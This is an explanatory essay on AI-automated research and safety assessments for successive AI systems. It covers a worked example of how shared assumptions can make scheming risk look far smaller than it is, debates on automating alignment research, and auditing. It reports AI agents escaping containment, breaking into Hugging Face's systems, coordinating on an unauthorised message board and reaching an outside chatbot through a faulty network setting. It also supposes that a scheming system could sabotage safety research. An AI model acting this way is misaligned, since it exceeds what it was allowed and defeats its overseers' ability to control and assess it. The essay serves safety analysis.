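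AI-written proposals may add to this bias. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) argues that funding already favours work that is easy to describe, and that language models may favour approaches that have already been written about extensively. Qian and colleagues' finding that AI-assisted proposals resemble recently funded ones is consistent with this.

Funders can choose milestones that suit the work. For the small-language project, a reasonable first-year result would be a usable dataset, which an expert could inspect without knowing what the research will find. For projects with no such intermediate product, a funder could set aside part of its budget, choose among them by lottery after a basic check, and audit a few at the end. It would have to accept that many will fail and that some failures will be hard to tell from bad work.

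## What this means for automated research and safety assessments

A funder can cap the number of proposals it reads, but a laboratory using AI agents gets finished results faster than its staff can read them. The laboratory may want to use those results before anyone has read them, which is riskiest when they concern whether the next AI system is safe.

### Results that nobody has had time to read

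Gusev and Bernal Neira supplied no scientific ideas to the agents that produced the 45 potential papers and eight laboratory proposals described earlier. For each run they described a scope, from one topic in quantum computing to a whole field of optimisation. They gave the agents papers and software, and told them to make progress and not to stop. A fresh agent with no memory of the work had to review every result. One run produced more notes on its first day than the researchers could read in a week. Of the 45 potential papers, 22 were complete drafts and 14 existed only as notes.

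The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. This is good evidence that the output is not nonsense, but weaker evidence about the rest than it seems. If five of the 45 papers were invalid and the researchers read ten at random, they would find no invalid papers 27% of the time, even if they recognised every one they read. If they caught only 30% of the invalid papers they read, they would find none 71% of the time.

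The papers that are easiest to check are not a random sample. The researchers chose which results to write up partly on the agents' recommendations, so the most promising results probably became drafts first. The researchers specialise in optimisation but took the physical-science topics from colleagues' fields, and on those topics they may be closer to non-expert reviewers.

Agents found and corrected every error the researchers know of, including some major ones, before any person had looked at the work. This shows that agent review catches some serious mistakes, but nobody independently reviewed the same material, so the number it missed is unknown.

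Gusev and Bernal Neira doubt that people should try to review everything, because a person can now approve far more work than they have read, and outsiders can't tell that kind of approval from a real review. The researchers would rather decide which results a field can accept with only machine checks and agent review, and which a person should understand before the field builds on them.

Heavy workloads also make careful review less attractive, according to a theoretical model in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* Suppose a reviewer saves three hours per paper by skimming, and considers the benefits of careful checking worth 20 hours of effort a month. With five papers a month, skimming saves only 15 hours, so the reviewer checks carefully. With ten, it saves 30 hours, so the reviewer skims. Authors then have more reason to write papers that merely look good. Those papers take less effort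 to produce, so the workload grows again.

In the model, a field can settle into either careful or superficial review under the same rules. Once most reviewers skim, a small reform may change nothing, but a large temporary one can have lasting effects if enough people change their habits together. The model has not been fitted to data, so we can't use it to judge how close any real field is to that point.

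### Using AI to judge the next AI

Some researchers hope to use AI agents for much of the work of *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. In the process Bowkis and colleagues describe, today's agents would help study whether the next, more capable system is safe. If the evidence is good enough, the developer would deploy that system, which would then help assess the one after it.

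Each round ends with an *overall safety assessment*, which combines many pieces of research to estimate whether the system is safe to deploy. For Bowkis and colleagues, this is the probability that the system is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but worry that honest agents and careful people could still produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

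Nobody can measure safety directly, because a developer can't give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and wait to see what it does. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the system, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about behaviour outside the tests. A system might answer a thousand test questions honestly because it has no reason to lie in any of them.

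Many of these judgements also have no clear test. Running a program shows whether it runs, but experts can reasonably disagree about how much can be learned from an experiment. Some judgements without a formal test are still easy, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. Judgements are dangerous when people tend to get them wrong in the same way, because an agent trained on human ratings will learn the same mistakes.

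Seemingly routine tasks also involve such judgements. An agent that searches for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the system did. Agents may eventually design the measures of safety as well. A flaw in one of those measures would affect all later research that tried to improve scores on it.

Finally, someone has to combine the findings, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that this can go wrong even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

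### Ten papers that share an assumption

They imagine ten papers that all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, each with evidence that a new system is not scheming. They give no probabilities, so the numbers here are invented. Of 1,000 systems like the new one, 200 are scheming. Each paper reports one test, which a safe system always passes and a scheming one passes half the time.

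If the tests are independent, each one halves the number of scheming systems that remain. After ten tests, about 0.2 of the 200 are left, along with all 800 safe systems. A system that passes all ten therefore has about a 1 in 4,100 chance of scheming.

Now suppose the shared theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case none of the tests can detect scheming and every system passes. On average, 20 of the 200 scheming systems pass all ten tests because the theory is wrong, and about 0.2 pass by luck. The chance that a system with ten passes is scheming is 20.2 in 820.2, or about 1 in 41. An assessor who treated the papers as independent would understate the risk by a factor of 100.

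| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | Chance of scheming with the shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | Less than 0.0001% | 2.4% |

The mistake hardly matters after one test, but it grows with the number of papers, because each extra paper lowers the assessor's estimate while the actual risk stays above 2.4%. Cheap research therefore makes the mistake worse. A team that could afford only three papers would report a 3% risk instead of the correct 5%, while a team with 20 papers would report almost no risk.

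Reviewing the papers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each paper is correct if the theory is correct. A study of the theory itself would be much more useful than further tests. If such a study lowered the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 1%, the risk after the original ten tests would fall to about 0.3%, which no number of extra tests of the old kind could achieve.

Papers can share errors because the agents that wrote them had the same training, their human reviewers have the same biases, or they use the same methods. It is easy to spot when two papers use the same technique, but other connections appear only when three or more papers are considered together. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins, knowing the first result doesn't help you predict the second, or whether the two match. But any two of these three facts determine the third, so an assessor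 who compared the facts only in pairs would wrongly conclude that they were unrelated.

An assessor could have an agent pick the few most important papers. A smaller set would be easier to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers use to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. A network would have given the right answer in the ten-paper example if someone had noticed the shared theory and included it.

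### Why later failures may come too late

Science often recovers from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity eventually led them to give up the idea. The mistake lasted for decades, but it wasn't catastrophic.

If a developer relies on a safety assessment that is too optimistic, the first clear sign of the error may be the harm the assessment was supposed to rule out. By then the approved system may also be helping to assess its successor, and a scheming system could sabotage that research. If each assessment had an independent 3% chance of wrongly approving a scheming system, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten generations would be 26%.

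So far, some failures have come early enough to learn from. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), OpenAI's models escaped their controls during an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" and tightened its requirements for training, testing and release.

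On 20 September, an agent in training used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

These incidents are evidence that developers can still correct mistakes after a failure. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current systems is often easy to catch, partly because the systems write out their intentions while reasoning. Their argument is about later systems that could hide their aims and do irreversible harm. The incidents do not show how close such systems are, but a company whose containment has failed twice in three months should not be too confident that it knows.

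### The case for starting with experiments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks the prospects depend on how people can check each kind of research. They can run experiments in physics or biology and check proofs in mathematics. In what he calls *conceptual research*, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they have a much poorer record of reaching agreement.

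Much alignment research is experimental. One study Carlsmith cites found that training language models on insecure computer code made them misbehave in other ways. Another team that doubts this result can test it by training a model themselves. Such experiments run at computer speed and are often cheap, so Carlsmith expects that people can check automated work of this kind about as well as they check other science.

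He would automate this experimental work first, then use much of it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with the AI's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and measure whether a debate between AIs helps those people find the mistakes.

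Carlsmith would also judge the system that produced the work, as people do with a colleague they know to be careful. Suppose people can grade problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train an AI on level 1 problems and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will do well at level 3. This fails if the AI is deliberately misleading them, so Carlsmith considers it especially important to detect and prevent scheming.

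Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this will be enough. Experimental safety research requires many of the judgements that people get wrong, including whether an experiment measures what it is meant to. Good results at levels 1 and 2 don't guarantee good results at level 3, where by assumption nobody can check the work. Existing methods such as debate break a question into parts but don't specify how to recombine uncertain answers that share the same errors.

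One argument for Carlsmith's plan is that people have to interpret results in every science, yet physics and biology have made progress. The plan also needs AI researchers that are only as good as the best human ones, and work at that level should be easier to check than the work of a far more capable system. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve these problems, because they want AI to do other work that is hard to evaluate. But Carlsmith concedes that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, since someone has to fit different kinds of evidence together, and that developers can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second try after a flawed safety assessment.

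Carlsmith's approach seems most convincing for errors in individual papers, which other researchers can often find by repeating an experiment. It is less convincing for the ten-paper problem, because repeating all ten experiments would give the same ten results. To learn how well people combine results like these, researchers would need many collections of findings for which they know the right conclusion. They can get such collections from other sciences, but they have no past examples of highly capable AI systems that they know were scheming.

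### Who reviews the assessments now

AI companies mostly review their own safety assessments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI described this as an aspiration and admitted that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

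In November, OpenAI explained its current process for releasing models in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A new model moves from isolated research to use by staff and then to public release. OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move, 日本時事新聞 reports. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

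Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the advisory group, made up of company leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Layered review of a safety assessment has the same weaknesses as other chains of approval. The company that writes the assessment also earns money from the release. But OpenAI has outsiders test its most capable models before public release and publishes safety results for its leading models.

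The risks begin before a model's external release, when staff start to use a model that can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applies its risk assessments to externally released models, and extends them to internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

Outside review is starting to become a legal requirement. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first US state to do so. In September 2026, OpenAI announced support for two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

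### What an outside auditor could see

How much an audit achieves will depend on what the auditor can see. In the ten-paper example, each kind of access would help with a different problem.

| What the auditor receives | What they could find |
|---|---|
| The published summary | A conclusion that goes beyond the evidence it cites |
| The full assessment and all ten papers | The shared theory, if they know enough to recognise it |
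| Code, logs and raw data | Tests that the company ran but left out |
| The AI system itself | Whether it passes new tests that don't depend on the theory |

After the Hugging Face break-in, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board the agents had set up, and about 700 that took part in the attack. Outsiders could not have counted them without detailed records of what the agents did, but such records would not show that ten studies depend on the same doubtful theory. An auditor has to read the studies together and understand the field to notice that.

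An auditor with little knowledge of AI could check that a company held every review it promised, but the company could hold them all and still approve a mistaken assessment. An outside auditor may be better placed than the staff to question a theory that everyone in the company accepts, though less so if they trained in the same small field. It would make sense to include someone known to disagree with the theory.

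A yearly audit may also be too slow. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol public on 9 July 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than two months later. An annual auditor could finish examining a model after the company had replaced it. To prevent a bad release, the auditor would have to see the assessment before the company decided whether to release the model, and someone would need the power to delay the release.

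### Tests that could settle some of this

Researchers can study many of these problems without a dangerous AI system. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can grade but non-experts can't, or research completed after an agent's training data ends. In both cases, somebody knows the right answer.

| Proposed test | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Non-experts judge work that experts can grade, with different kinds of help | Which kinds of help improve their judgement |
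| Non-experts and agents try to solve research problems that others have already solved | Which ways of organising the team give correct results |
| Agents predict groups of related events | Whether they combine connected evidence correctly |
| One team hides errors in a collection of papers and another searches for them with AI help | Which errors escape review |
| Agents condense many papers into a few new ones | Whether people can review less material without losing important information |

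Existing experiments cover parts of this list. The debate experiment by Carro and colleagues resembles the first test, but it had no specialist-verified answers. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage* is closer to the hidden-error test. Its human auditors did only slightly better than chance, but they judged separate research projects and did not have to combine them into one conclusion.

Bowkis and colleagues would score a condensed version of a set of papers by how well another agent can use it to predict the original papers' conclusions. If all the originals depend on a false theory, a condensed version with a perfect score would preserve the error. Still, a person with three papers to read instead of 300 would have more time to question the theory.

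The ten-paper problem would be fairly easy to test. Experts could assemble sets of ten studies on a question with a known answer. In some sets, all ten studies would depend on an assumption that the experts know to be false. One group of non-experts would read each set and judge alone whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Another group would do the same with an AI that lists the assumptions the studies share. The researchers would need about 93 independent judgements of flawed sets from each group to distinguish a detection rate of 30% from one of 50% by the usual statistical standards. They would also need sets without the flaw to measure false alarms.

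Such a test would measure the gap between non-experts and today's experts. The gap between experts and a much more capable AI system could be larger, and no human expert could reliably grade the answers.
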